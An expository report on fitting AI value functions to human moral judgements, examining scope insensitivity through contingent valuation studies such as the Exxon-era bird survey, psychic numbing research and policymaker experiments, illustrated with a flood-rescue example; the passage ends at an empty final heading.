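# Learning AI value functions from human moral judgements: how numbers of victims should count

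## From moral judgements to a value function

A value function is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good or bad it is. Developers who want an AI system to weigh outcomes roughly as people do can collect people's moral judgements, fit a value function to them, and train the system to favour outcomes that score well. Those judgements depend only weakly on the number of victims, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. People seldom rate a harm to 10,000 people as a hundred times worse than the same harm to 100. A system that learns from such judgements may acquire the same insensitivity, and its designers have to decide whether to keep it or correct it.

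Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) argue in *Bounded Morality* that if human morality reflects the limits of human cognition, a system that directly imitates human judgements risks reproducing those limits. Their argument is theoretical and covers far more than numbers of victims, but numbers are a convenient case for examining it because one can write down exactly what a stronger or weaker response to them would be.

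The example here is a rescue system that has enough boats and crews for one operation after a flood. It can save either 100 people in a village or 10,000 in a town. Any function that gives more value to saving more lives ranks the town first. Functions differ in how much more value they give to saving the town, and this difference determines what the system does when the town operation is less certain to succeed, requires more resources, or competes with a goal other than saving lives.

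### What the number stands for

Economists and decision theorists usually call a function of this kind a utility function. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard picture, in which each outcome has a single number and a person chooses the action that makes that number highest on average. The usual justification is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) explains that the theorem starts only from whether a person prefers one of two options or likes both equally. If these preferences obey a few axioms, some utility function reproduces them all.

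People do not follow the axioms very well. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models from human feedback, Lambert says that essentially none of the conditions hold for the people who supply the data. Their preferences drift while they work, depend on how the question is framed, and in complicated cases can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. So anyone who fits a value function to human judgements is imposing an approximation, and the choice of its form matters more than the theorem might suggest.

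Two other fields use the term "value function" differently. One is reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and collecting rewards. There, the value of a state is the total future reward the system can expect from that state onwards, given how it behaves. A state in which rescue boats are fuelled and crewed has high value in this sense before anyone has been saved, because rescues tend to follow. In this report, the value function assigns a number to the rescue itself, which is closer to what reinforcement learning calls reward.

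Prospect theory, the account of risky choice that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, also has a value function. It is a curve over gains and losses, measured from a reference point, and it describes how people choose rather than how they should. If the boats go to the village, the result is a gain of 100 lives for someone who expected all 10,100 people to die, and a loss of 10,000 for someone who expected everyone to be saved. Prospect theory gives those two descriptions different values, whereas a value function over outcomes gives them the same value because the same people live and die.

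### How judgements reach a system

The most direct method is to ask people for a number. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* reports a 2023 experiment that did this. The researchers took situations from ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios, rewrote them by hand as single actions, and asked people to score the morality of each. An artificial agent then chose among the actions and received the human score as its reward. The researchers acknowledge that people weigh complex considerations in such judgements and that human values are generally hard to quantify, so one score per action is a working simplification.

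A rating scale has a maximum, which limits how much worse a judge can rate a larger number of deaths. A judge who rates the deaths of 100 people nine out of ten for badness has only one point left for the deaths of 10,000. Ratings will therefore flatten near the top whatever the judge believes, and so will a value function fitted to them.

Choices between pairs avoid that problem, since a judge only has to pick the better of two outcomes. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) applies this idea to the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare. The model describes each outcome by counts of features, so three elderly characters give the feature "old" a value of 3. It multiplies each count by a weight, adds the results to get a utility, and turns the difference between two utilities into a probability that the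 respondent will intervene. The researchers then infer the weights from a respondent's decisions.

The model multiplies each count by a fixed weight, so three elderly characters contribute exactly three times as much as one. The researchers chose this form for simplicity, and it is reasonable for their purpose of comparing features. But the form assumes this proportionality, and no pattern of decisions by respondents could have changed it.

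Developers of language models mostly use pairs as well. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that developers commonly train on rankings of responses and keep ratings as supplementary information. In some early work, annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other, and the developers then reduced the answers to a binary signal, better or worse, for training. This discards the strength of the preference, which is what one would most like to know about how numbers count. A judge who finds saving 10,000 people slightly better than saving 100 leaves the same record as one who finds it overwhelmingly better. One can recover some of this information from how often people choose each option, but only with a choice model, a formula that brings its own assumptions.

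The records go into a reward model, a second model that learns to score responses the judges never saw. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* sets out the whole pipeline in three steps:

1. Developers train a language model that can follow users' questions.
2. They collect human preferences and train a reward model on them.
3. They let the language model produce responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards higher scores.

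The reward model's score combines everything that influenced the annotators. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, along with the annotators' own psychology and the interface they used. The model also scores pieces of text, so a text that recommends the town may score well because it is clear and polite. A reward model of this kind therefore contains no explicit curve for the value of lives. To estimate one, a researcher has to vary the number of victims in otherwise identical texts and measure how the score changes.

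There is good reason to expect quirks in human judgements to carry over into a value function learned from them. Lambert describes annotators who favour long answers or give too much weight to how a response begins, and says that such biases pass easily into the final model. Whether a weak response to the number of victims carries over in the same way has to be measured separately. Outsiders can seldom trace it through the training data, because as of 2026 no open model came with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers had collected them.

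Written principles now supplement human judgements. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a new "constitution", a long document on the values it wants Claude to have. Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses. According to Fortune (2026), the underlying method has the AI critique and revise its own responses using the principles, so that training does not rely on human feedback alone. A principle could in theory specify how numbers of victims should count, but a general instruction to avoid harm does not. A model that ranks responses under such an instruction must still get its sense of how much worse 10,000 deaths are than 100 from another source, presumably human writing.

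### Linear, concave and bounded functions

Judges answer a limited set of questions, and a system will have to evaluate cases outside that set. If they compared rescues of 5 and 50 people, their answers do not by themselves determine the value of saving 10,000. Sotala makes a related point about preferences in general, using the example of American law, which once gave landowners control of the space above their land, extending upwards indefinitely. Aeroplanes made that unworkable, and Congress and the Supreme Court cut the right back. A record of the old preference, without the reasons behind it, would have given them no guidance on how to do so. With numbers of victims, the function's values for numbers that the judges did not consider depend on the shape that designers choose for it.

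*N* is the number of people saved. A value function is linear, in the sense used here, if each additional person saved adds the same amount of value. It is concave if each additional person adds less than the one before. It is bounded if its value never exceeds some finite limit, however many people are saved.

| Function | Shape | *N* = 1 | *N* = 100 | *N* = 10,000 | Value of 10,000 relative to 100 |
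|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *N* | linear, no ceiling | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 times |
| √*N* | concave, no ceiling | 1 | 10 | 100 | 10 times |
| ln(1 + *N*) | concave, no ceiling | 0.69 | 4.62 | 9.21 | 2.0 times |
| 1 − e^(−*N*/1,000) | concave, ceiling at 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0952 | 0.99995 | 10.5 times |

Each row has its own units, so values can be compared only within a row. All four functions equal zero when nobody is saved. To achieve this, the logarithmic function uses 1 + *N*, since the logarithm of *N* alone tends to minus infinity as *N* approaches zero.

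The logarithm has no upper limit, although it grows so slowly that it is easy to mistake for a bounded function. It reaches any value *v*, however large, at e^*v* − 1 people, so it reaches 20 at about 485 million people. The function in the last row is bounded, but it rises far more steeply than the logarithm between 100 and 10,000 people. Above 10,000, the logarithm rises faster. It goes from 9.2 at 10,000 people to 13.8 at a million, whereas the bounded function is already within 0.00005 of its limit at 10,000.

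The bounded function is also nearly linear for small numbers of victims, with 100 people counting about 95 times as much as one. A researcher who tested it only on small accidents would probably conclude that it valued lives in proportion to their number. The constant 1,000 determines where the curve bends, and there is no mathematical reason to choose 1,000 over 100 or a billion.

A bounded function need not be concave. For example, a function that assigns 0 to rescuing fewer than 1,000 people and 1 to rescuing 1,000 or more is bounded, but it isn't concave because it jumps at 1,000. The "bounded" in *Bounded Morality* is unrelated and refers to limited time, information and computing power. For harms, the same shapes describe how bad the harm is, and the value is the negative of that amount.

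A designer also has to say what *N* counts, because the same curve can give opposite rankings depending on that choice. Suppose the boats could reach twenty villages of 100 people each instead of the town. If the system takes the square root for each village separately and adds the results, the villages score 200 and the town scores 100. If it takes the square root of the total number saved, the villages score about 45 and the town still scores 100.

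### Expected utility

The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. If the town operation has a 5 per cent chance of saving all 10,000 people and otherwise saves nobody, its expected utility on the linear function is 0.05 × 10,000 + 0.95 × 0 = 500. Lambert traces the idea of weighting outcomes by their chances to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662.

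Now suppose the village operation is certain to succeed. Under the linear function, the village is worth 100 and the town 0.05 × 10,000 = 500, so the system sends the boats to the town. Under the square root, the village is worth 10 and the town 0.05 × 100 = 5, so the boats go to the village. The system also chooses the village under the logarithm and the bounded function. The town becomes the better choice once its chance of success passes 1 per cent under the linear function, about 10 per cent under the square root and the bounded function, and just over 50 per cent under the logarithm.

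### Three decisions

Building a value function from moral judgements involves decisions about victims, judges and risk. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separate similar issues in criticising the dominant approach to AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values). They distinguish three assumptions: modelling one person's preferences with a utility function, using expected utility as a standard of rationality, and aggregating many people's preferences. They note that most approaches make at least two of these assumptions.

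**How value grows with the number of victims.** The shapes in the table are different ways of adding up harms or benefits to different people. We would have to choose among them even if there were only one judge and no uncertainty.

The value function depends on how the designer combines the ratings of different judges. Suppose one judge holds that saving 10,000 people is 100 times as good as saving 100, and another holds that it is twice as good. The arithmetic mean of their ratios is 51 and the geometric mean is about 14. Choosing between these means is a decision about how to treat disagreement, though the result will look like a position on the value of lives. Pooled choices can hide the disagreement altogether. If each judge answers once and 70 per cent pick the same rescue plan, everyone may lean mildly towards it, or seven in ten may be sure of it and the rest sure of the opposite.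 A reward model trained only on the pooled choices will fit the same difference in value in both cases.

**How to treat risk.** A designer can hold that 10,000 lives matter exactly a hundred times as much as 100 and still add a separate rule against long shots, which forbids the system to gamble on a 5 per cent chance. Researchers who infer values from choices between gambles can mistake a dislike of risk for a view about how much lives matter. A judge who sends the boats to the village may think that each further life matters less, or may count every life equally and dislike the high chance of saving nobody. The choice is the same either way, so researchers who want to know how value grows with numbers also need judgements about cases with certain outcomes.

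## Scope insensitivity in what people will pay

Surveys that ask what people would pay for a benefit are one source of such judgements, because they usually describe the benefit as certain. In this method, which economists call contingent valuation, researchers describe something with no market price, such as cleaner lakes or fewer dead birds, and ask for the most a household would pay for it. They can describe different quantities to different groups to see how the amount people say they would pay changes with the quantity.

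### Scope elasticity

Scope elasticity is the percentage change in a response for a one per cent change in the number affected. An elasticity of 1 means that payment rises in proportion to the number, and 0 means that it does not rise at all. If people give the response *R*₁ for the number *N*₁ and *R*₂ for *N*₂, the average elasticity between the two is

ε = ln(*R*₂ / *R*₁) / ln(*N*₂ / *N*₁).

A payment that doubles when the number rises tenfold therefore has an elasticity of ln 2 / ln 10, or 0.30.

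The same formula applies to value functions. Between 100 and 10,000 people, the elasticities in the flood example are 1 for the linear function, 0.5 for the square root, 0.15 for the logarithm and 0.51 for the bounded function. The square root's elasticity is the same for any number of people, but the bounded function's falls from close to 1 for small accidents to close to 0 above 10,000 people.

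### The bird study

The most cited example of scope insensitivity comes from *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992). After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, Exxon expected the government to claim damages for harm to wildlife that most Americans would never see. Contingent valuation was the likely way to price that harm. Exxon hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina, who set out to test whether the method's estimates varied with the size of a loss.

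The researchers chose a less emotive subject than the spill itself. Migratory waterfowl were dying in open ponds of waste oil along the Central Flyway, one of the four main migration routes in the United States. The researchers described a possible federal rule that would make owners cover the ponds with wire nets, and explained that oil companies would pass on the cost in higher prices. They then asked respondents the most their household would agree to pay each year.

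Shoppers at two malls in Georgia completed 1,205 questionnaires in May and June 1991. Each shopper randomly received one of three versions, which differed only in how many bird deaths the nets would prevent and how that number compared with the 8.5 million waterfowl on the flyway.

| Deaths prevented each year | Share of the flyway's waterfowl, as described | Usable answers | Mean payment | Median payment | Standard deviation |
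|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | much less than 1 per cent | 288 | $80 | $25 | $187 |
| 20,000 | less than 1 per cent | 286 | $78 | $25 | $132 |
| 200,000 | about 2 per cent | 281 | $88 | $25 | $166 |

People usually quote the mean, which rose by 10 per cent when the number of birds was multiplied by 100, an elasticity of about 0.02. The median did not change, so its elasticity is zero. The researchers' tests of the distributions found no significant difference between any two groups. The answers vary a great deal, but not enough to hide a strong response. A rough calculation from the standard deviations and group sizes gives a 95 per cent interval for the elasticity of about −0.05 to 0.10.

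The table leaves out 350 answers. Of these, 206 were not numbers and 95 were zeros that the researchers interpreted as protests against the question, for instance because the respondent thought the oil companies should pay. The researchers removed the other 49 as outliers or implausibly large. They report that other rules for excluding answers did not materially change the results.

Exxon had an interest in the outcome, because a method that produced about the same value for 2,000 birds as for 200,000 would be weak evidence in court. Kevin Boyle, one of the team, later wrote that the company did not influence the choice of topics or how the studies were run. William Desvousges, who led the work, recalled expecting the survey to pass the test easily.

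A more serious worry is that some respondents may have estimated what the programme would cost instead of what it was worth to them. Many participants in early focus groups did this, and the wording the researchers added to prevent it may not have worked for everyone. A net costs the same however many birds it saves, so a respondent who offered a fair share of the cost of the nets had no reason to offer more for 200,000 birds.

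### Moral satisfaction and attitudes

Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch gave a more general explanation in 1992. They argued that people who answer such surveys are stating what they would pay for the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause. A small cause can provide nearly as much of that satisfaction as a large one.

Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, reproduces the figures from Kahneman and Knetsch's telephone survey. One group would pay a mean of $136 for better environmental services. A second would pay $152 for better disaster preparedness, which Kahneman and Knetsch treated as part of those services. A third would pay $123 for rescue equipment and personnel, a part of disaster preparedness. But when the first group divided its $136, it allotted only $14 to rescue equipment and personnel, about a ninth of what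 the third group would pay for the same improvement alone.

Carson, who defends contingent valuation, replies that the first group had little reason to think "environmental services" included disaster preparedness. He also argues that standard economics predicts the drop from $123 to $14, because people who have already bought other good things have less money left and less need for another. As for moral satisfaction, he says an economist need not care why people would pay, provided they really would.

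That last reply is adequate for a cost-benefit analysis, but less so for a value function over outcomes. If people pay for the satisfaction of giving, their payments measure that satisfaction, and a system trained to maximise it would have the wrong goal.

In 1999, Kahneman, Ilana Ritov and David Schkade developed a related account that treated the dollar amounts as expressions of an attitude, much like ratings of how strongly people feel about an issue. Someone who reads about the ponds pictures one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers, and the feeling it arouses determines how much they say they would pay. The picture is the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. On this account, better arithmetic in the survey would not help much, because respondents never formed a value for the total.

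The OECD describes a 2012 review in which the economist Jerry Hausman concluded that respondents "invent their answers on the fly". It also lists several replies from defenders of the method.

### Scope tests

In 1993 an expert panel convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration recommended that surveys of this kind be required to pass a scope test. In a scope test, researchers ask separate groups about different amounts of a good and check whether the group offered more of it would pay significantly more.

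Many surveys do find sensitivity to scope. Carson lists more than 30 studies in which separate groups gave significantly different answers, on subjects including deaths in car accidents, risks in drinking water and the survival of sea turtles. In 19 of them, much of the value came from goods that respondents would not use themselves. He found only a handful of studies without a clear response to scope, and attributes most of those to small samples, poor descriptions or hurried interviews. His list is good evidence that scope insensitivity is not inevitable, but weaker evidence about how often it occurs, since he was collecting counterexamples and counted a study if any of its comparisons was significant at the 10 per cent level.

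Some scope insensitivity has a sensible explanation. In one survey, people would pay less to preserve all of Kentucky's horse farms than to preserve 75 per cent of them, probably because they doubted that all of them could be preserved. Respondents who doubt that a large programme will succeed will offer less for it, which hides part of their response to its size.

The statistical method matters too. In another Exxon-sponsored project, Peter Diamond and colleagues asked separate groups about three wilderness areas of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres. They tested for any difference in payments and found no significant one (p = 0.42). Carson and a colleague took the order of the sizes into account by fitting a line to the same data, and found that payment rose with acreage (p = 0.01).

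Carson also reanalysed the bird data. After trimming the highest and lowest answers, he found a significant rise of about $8.50 for each additional percentage point of the bird population saved. But he concedes that the trimmed means do not rise steadily, and that the study should probably count as evidence of insensitivity. In a smaller repetition, 87 people thought aloud while answering the same questionnaire. Their median payments were $25, $30 and $50, and Carson again found a significant increase using regression.

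### Detecting a response and finding an adequate one

A scope test can show that payments rise with scope, but a statistically significant rise may still be very small. The elasticities below are calculated from Carson's figures.

| Comparison | Increase in quantity | Change in payment | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird study, means | 100 times | $80 to $88 | 0.02 |
| Bird study, regression on trimmed data | 100 times | about $48 to $64 | 0.07 |
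| Birds, thinking aloud, medians | 100 times | $25 to $50 | 0.15 |
| One wilderness area compared with all 57, means | about 10 times | $29 to $79 | 0.44 |

The last three comparisons come from data that show a significant response, but their elasticities range from 0.07 to 0.44. The 8-dollar difference in the first row would probably also have been significant in a larger survey. With the same spread of answers, a survey with about 7,700 people in each group would have had a four in five chance of detecting it. If it had been detected, the survey would have passed its scope test with an elasticity of 0.02.

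Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, looked for studies that would let them judge whether payments varied enough with scope, and found three. In two of them, payments did not vary enough. The third had passed the standard test, but they calculated that its response was still too small, and that neither diminishing value nor the availability of substitutes could explain the shortfall. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), who ran the third study, say in *On the adequacy of scope test results* that the criticism rests on a misreading of their survey and is therefore invalid.

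One way to judge adequacy is an adding-up test. Researchers could ask one group what they would pay to save 20,000 birds, a second what they would pay to save 2,000, and a third what they would pay to save another 18,000 when the first 2,000 are already safe. The second and third amounts should add up to roughly the first. The test allows for later birds being worth less, because the third group values only those birds. If the first two groups gave the means from the bird study, $78 and $80, the third would have to value its 18,000 birds at minus $2 for the amounts to add up.

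The test depends on assumptions about preferences. Carson cites work showing that the sums need not match exactly under some ordinary models of preference, for instance because paying for the first part leaves a household with less money for the second. Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, treats responsiveness to scope as a matter of economic as well as statistical significance. Elasticity helps because it measures the size of the response, but someone still has to decide what size would be reasonable.

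### Limited budgets and diminishing willingness to pay

An elasticity of 1 would be too much to expect over a hundredfold range. A household that pays $80 for 2,000 birds would have to pay $8,000 a year for 200,000. The typical household in the survey earned between $25,000 and $50,000, so $8,000 would have been 16 to 32 per cent of its income.

The effect of income on payment can be worked out. Suppose saving birds has a value *m*, and each further dollar a household gives up hurts more than the last, according to the logarithm of its remaining income. One of the models that Desvousges and colleagues set out then gives the payment *W* from an income *y* as

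*W* = *y*(1 − e^(−*m*)).

For a household with $40,000, a payment of $80 corresponds to *m* = 0.002. If 200,000 birds are worth a hundred times as much as 2,000, *m* is 0.2 and the household should pay about $7,260, which gives an elasticity of 0.98. Each further dollar is harder to give up, but this explains hardly any of the gap between 0.02 and 1.

Perhaps people keep a small mental budget for good causes. If *y* is only $200, the same formula gives $80 for the first 2,000 birds and almost the full $200 for 200,000. That is an elasticity of 0.2, even though the value of the birds has risen a hundredfold. A small budget could explain many of the weak responses in the literature. It does not fit the bird study well, because payment should have reached about $199 for 20,000 birds, but the actual mean was $78. It would fit only if the smallest programme used up almost all of the budget.

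Diminishing value has a similar difficulty as an explanation. Going by the mean amounts households would pay, the first 2,000 birds were worth 4 cents each to a household, and the next 198,000 about four thousandths of a cent each. Value per bird would have to fall a thousandfold, even though all 200,000 birds made up only about 2 per cent of the flyway's waterfowl. Economic theory permits such a preference, but it is hard to think of a reason for it.

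These limits matter less when people rate outcomes or choose between them without paying anything. In *What policymakers want* (2026), for example, participants saw tables describing two programmes and said which, if either, they would recommend for testing or implementation. The researchers varied features such as cost and the size of the evaluation sample. If people respond weakly to the number of victims in such questions, the explanation must be something other than their own budgets.

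### Separate and joint evaluation

Each participant in the bird study saw only one number of birds, which psychologists call separate evaluation. In joint evaluation, a person sees two or more cases side by side. The psychologist Christopher Hsee argues that some quantities are hard to judge in isolation, and that people give them more weight when they can compare them with something. Most people don't know whether 20,000 is a large number of birds to lose in a year, though they know how they feel about a bird covered in oil. If they see 2,000 next to 20,000, they can at least tell which problem is bigger.

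According to Carson, surveys that ask the same person about several amounts almost always find that willingness to pay varies with scope. Critics reply that this proves little, because respondents try to be consistent and will offer more for whatever is larger. Carson answers with a survey about three successive rises in the water level of Mono Lake in California. People valued the second rise more than the first, but the third much less than either. The third rise would have toppled many of the lake's famous mineral towers, so respondents were considering the consequences as well as the amount of water. This shows that people who value several amounts together don't always respond mechanically that more is better, but it doesn't show how much more they think they ought to pay for a larger amount.

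Moral judgements collected for an AI system can be separate evaluations, such as ratings of a single action, or joint ones, such as choices between two outcomes. The value function learned from ratings could be much flatter than the one learned from the same judges' choices, even before the ceiling on the rating scale has any effect.

### Policymakers and programme impact

Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, measured how side-by-side presentation affected people who help to decide on real programmes. The participants were 192 federal employees across 22 US government agencies (Office of Evaluation Sciences, *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*). Each participant read about six hypothetical programmes and gave the highest cost at which they would support funding each one from their department's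 budget. Toma and Bell varied how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted and whether it changed the ultimate outcome or only an intermediate one. They combined these features into a measure of impact in person-years.

When participants saw one programme at a time, the elasticity was 0.33, so ten times the impact raised the valuation by a factor of about 2.1. When they saw two similar programmes side by side, the elasticity was 0.59 and the factor was about 3.9. A second aid raised the elasticity by 0.20. It showed the annual cost per person affected, which participants could have calculated from the information they already had.

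A representative sample of 500 Americans started with a lower elasticity, 0.21. According to the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, side-by-side presentation raised it by 0.25 and the cost calculator by 0.17. When Toma and Bell gave people both aids, the effect roughly doubled, which would put the elasticity at around 0.6.

They explain the results with a simple model. A policymaker gives programme impact the weight *w* and everything else, such as political appeal, the weight 1 − *w*. But impact is hard to assess, so the policymaker mixes the evidence *m* with a prior guess *p*:

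perceived impact = λ*m* + (1 − λ)*p*.

The response to impact is then *w*λ. A low *w* reflects a preference, since the policymaker cares about other things, while a low λ reflects difficulty. If the aids change only λ, the gain from them measures how much difficulty had been suppressing the response. If side-by-side presentation removed all the difficulty, *w* would be 0.59, and λ would have been about 0.56 when participants saw one programme at a time. If some difficulty remained, *w* would be higher and the original λ lower.

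Other results also point to difficulty as an explanation. People who felt more certain of their valuations responded more strongly to impact, as did members of the public who were better with numbers. But showing two programmes on one screen may also lead participants to think they should give different answers. This could explain some of the increase, in which case too much of it would be attributed to λ in the model.

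Hsee and colleagues proposed another aid, unit asking, to raise more money for charity. A fundraiser first asks what a donor would give to help one person in need, then what the donor would give for the whole group. Suppose someone would give $10 for one child and, if asked directly, $15 for a group of twenty. After saying $10 for one, the donor can see that $15 amounts to 75 cents a child, and may decide to give more. The first question makes the number easier to use, but it also puts pressure on the donor to be consistent, and a larger donation could be due to either or both. Toma and Bell note that psychologists' attempts to make people more responsive to scope in the laboratory have not replicated consistently.

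If the elasticities for policymakers applied to the flood rescue, a value function fitted to judgements of one operation at a time would assign saving the town about 4.6 times the value of saving the village. A function fitted to side-by-side judgements would assign it about 15 times the value. A system using the side-by-side function would send the boats to the town even if the chance of success there were only 10 per cent. With the other function, it would do so only if the chance were above about 22 per cent.

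## Psychic numbing in judgements about lives

People often respond only weakly to the number of victims, even when the victims are humans rather than ducks. Psychologists have found this by asking people, often students, to rate aid programmes, spend imaginary budgets or give away small sums of money, and they call it psychic numbing. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used the term in the 1960s for the reaction to overwhelming threats, as when survivors of Hiroshima said that they very quickly ceased to feel. Psychologists have since widened it to cover any loss of feeling or concern as the number of victims grows.

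### Slovic's curves

In 2007 the psychologist Paul Slovic drew four curves to show how the response to a disaster might depend on the number of lives at risk. Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015), in *Scope insensitivity*, give formulas for them. *R* is the response, such as the amount of aid, *X* is the response to one victim and *N* is the number of victims. For illustration, the table sets *X* to 1, the exponent *b* to 1.2 for the threatened group and 0.5 for numbing and fade, and the threshold *T* to 1,000.

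| Curve | Formula | *R* for 100 victims | *R* for 10,000 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal value for each life | *R* = *XN* | 100 | 10,000 |
| Threatened group | *R* = *XN* up to *T*, then *XN*^*b* with *b* above 1 | 100 | 63,096 |
| Psychophysical numbing | *R* = *XN*^*b* with *b* between 0 and 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Compassion fade | *R* = *XN*^(−*b*) with *b* between 0 and 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Slovic offered the linear and threatened-group curves as defensible ways to value lives, and the numbing and fade curves as descriptions of how people often respond. The threatened-group curve steepens because when the last members of a people die, the group itself is also lost.

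Taken literally, the formula for that curve is flawed because it has a jump. With the values in the table, the response is 1,000 for 1,000 victims and almost 4,000 for 1,001. Writing the upper part as *R* = *XT*(*N*/*T*)^*b* removes the jump and gives a response of about 15,800 for 10,000 victims.

On the numbing curve, *b* is the scope elasticity, and the square-root value function has *b* = 0.5. Compassion fade has a negative elasticity. Its curve falls from the first victim onwards, so the total response to a hundred people is smaller than the response to one of them alone.

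### How large a war seems

The numbing curve comes from research on the senses. From the 1950s on, the psychologist S. S. Stevens found that sensations such as brightness grow as a power of the physical stimulus, usually with an exponent below 1. If the exponent is 0.5, a light has to be four times as intense to look twice as bright.

Summers, Slovic and two colleagues looked for the same pattern in how people perceive the death tolls of wars. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) reports that they found an exponent of 0.32, and that a war with nine times the deaths of another therefore seemed about three times as large. This is a miscalculation, because with that exponent the war would seem only about twice as large (9^0.32 ≈ 2.0). For it to seem three times as large, either the exponent would have to be 0.5 or the war would need about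 31 times the deaths.

When the researchers presented the same casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, judgements were almost proportional to the number of deaths, with an exponent of 0.99. A hundredfold increase in deaths would make a war seem about 4 times as large when presented per war and about 95 times as large when presented per day. A property of human values should not change this much with the unit of time. Participants were also judging how large the wars were, and a person can misjudge a death toll while believing that every death in it matters equally.

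### Lives saved and lives at risk

In the first experiment by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, 54 students imagined that they were officials of a small developing country, choosing between programmes that cost about the same. Two of the programmes would supply clean water to Rwandan refugees with cholera in neighbouring Zaire. Each would save 4,500 lives, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000.

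The students first compared each camp with a domestic programme for roads or jobs, rather than with the other camp, on a scale from −6 (strong preference for the domestic programme) to +6 (strong preference for the refugees). The small camp averaged 0.45 and the large camp −0.20. When the researchers later asked where it was better to save lives, 44 per cent of the students chose the smaller camp, 14 per cent the larger, and 42 per cent had no preference.

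Someone could sensibly prefer the smaller camp because scarce water could start a riot in a large and desperate crowd, or because people there might catch the disease again. But only one student mentioned riots. Seven mentioned contagion, and several of them used it to argue for the larger camp.

In the second experiment, 162 students rated the benefit of sending a water-purification plane to various camps from 0 to 8. The plane would keep about 1,500 people alive each day wherever it went. This would meet a further 45 per cent of the need for clean water in a small camp and 2 per cent in a large one. The average rating was 6.46 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones, and the students chose to send the plane in 93 per cent of cases for small camps and 59 per cent for large ones. The researchers had already excluded the 17 per cent of students who wrongly believed that the plane would save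 many more people in a small camp.

The students also rated a plane whose equipment had only a 60 per cent chance of working. On average it would save 900 people a day, 600 fewer than the reliable plane, but its rating was only a third of a point lower (5.33 against 5.67). Moving a plane to a larger camp lowered its rating by almost two points, even though it would save just as many people.

In the third experiment, 165 students imagined they were in charge of a charitable foundation. Three institutions had each requested $10 million for a new treatment, and the students stated the smallest number of lives each treatment would have to save in a year to deserve the money.

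| Deaths from the disease each year | Median number of lives required | Share of deaths | Grant per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 9,000 | 60% | $1,111 |
| 160,000 | 60,000 | 38% | $167 |
| 290,000 | 100,000 | 34% | $100 |

These medians come only from the 65 per cent of students whose requirement rose with the size of the disease. Between the smallest and largest disease, their median requirement had an elasticity of 0.81, where 1 means always demanding the same share of deaths and 0 means always demanding the same number of lives. Another 28 per cent gave the same number for every disease. Their median was only 100 lives, or $100,000 a life, so they were willing to pay far more per life than the first group.

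The same students then ranked three treatments for a single grant. One would save 10,000 people, or 67 per cent of those at risk. The others would save 15,000 (9 per cent) and 20,000 (7 per cent). This time 60 per cent of students ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, and 16 per cent by the proportion. The students could now see the numbers of lives saved side by side, so this result fits the stronger response to scope that researchers find in joint evaluation.

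### Why the number at risk matters

These experiments kept the number of people saved constant, or asked what it should be, and varied the number at risk. That is a different quantity from the *N* in a value function for rescues. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues connect the two through prospect theory, by supposing that people see a rescue as a reduction in a death toll. If the badness of *D* deaths is √*D*, then saving *s* people is worth

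√*D* − √(*D* − *s*).

If everyone in each camp would otherwise die, saving 4,500 people is worth 24.3 in the camp of 11,000 and 4.5 in the camp of 250,000, because each life saved is worth more as the death toll approaches zero.

A rescue system with this function would make some very bad decisions. In the flood, saving all 100 villagers would be worth 10, while saving 1,800 of the town's 10,000 people would be worth only 9.4, so the system would send the boats to the village. It would choose the town only if it could save more than 1,900 people there. Adding the deaths in both places before taking the square root fixes this, because both rescues then reduce the same total and the system always chooses the one that saves more people.

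People may also favour larger proportions because, as Dickert and colleagues point out, saving 80 per cent of the people at risk is clearly good, whereas saving 80 lives is hard to judge in isolation. According to *Pseudoinefficacy*, people also feel less good about helping a child when they are aware of others who cannot be helped. Someone who reads about a camp of 250,000 may think mainly of the people the water will not reach.

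None of these explanations gives a reason to value a life more in a small camp, but Dickert and colleagues mention one that might. If the students thought the loss of 4,500 people would threaten the small camp's survival, their answers would fit the threatened-group curve. This explanation seems less natural for the disease experiment, where the victims do not form a community.

Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization*, repeated the two refugee experiments in five samples, with 4,799 American and British participants in total. They replicated the ratings of the water plane twice. They tried three times to replicate the comparisons with domestic programmes and failed each time. Participants instead preferred to save the smaller proportion of lives, and these reversed effects were roughly as large as the original one.

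Ziano and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including the method of comparison and the priority people give to their own country. Perhaps a larger camp seems a more serious emergency when the alternative is a road at home, but the benefit of one plane seems smaller when people rate it on its own. Whatever the cause, researchers who collected judgements with only one of these methods would wrongly predict the direction of the preference under the other.

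### One child and eight

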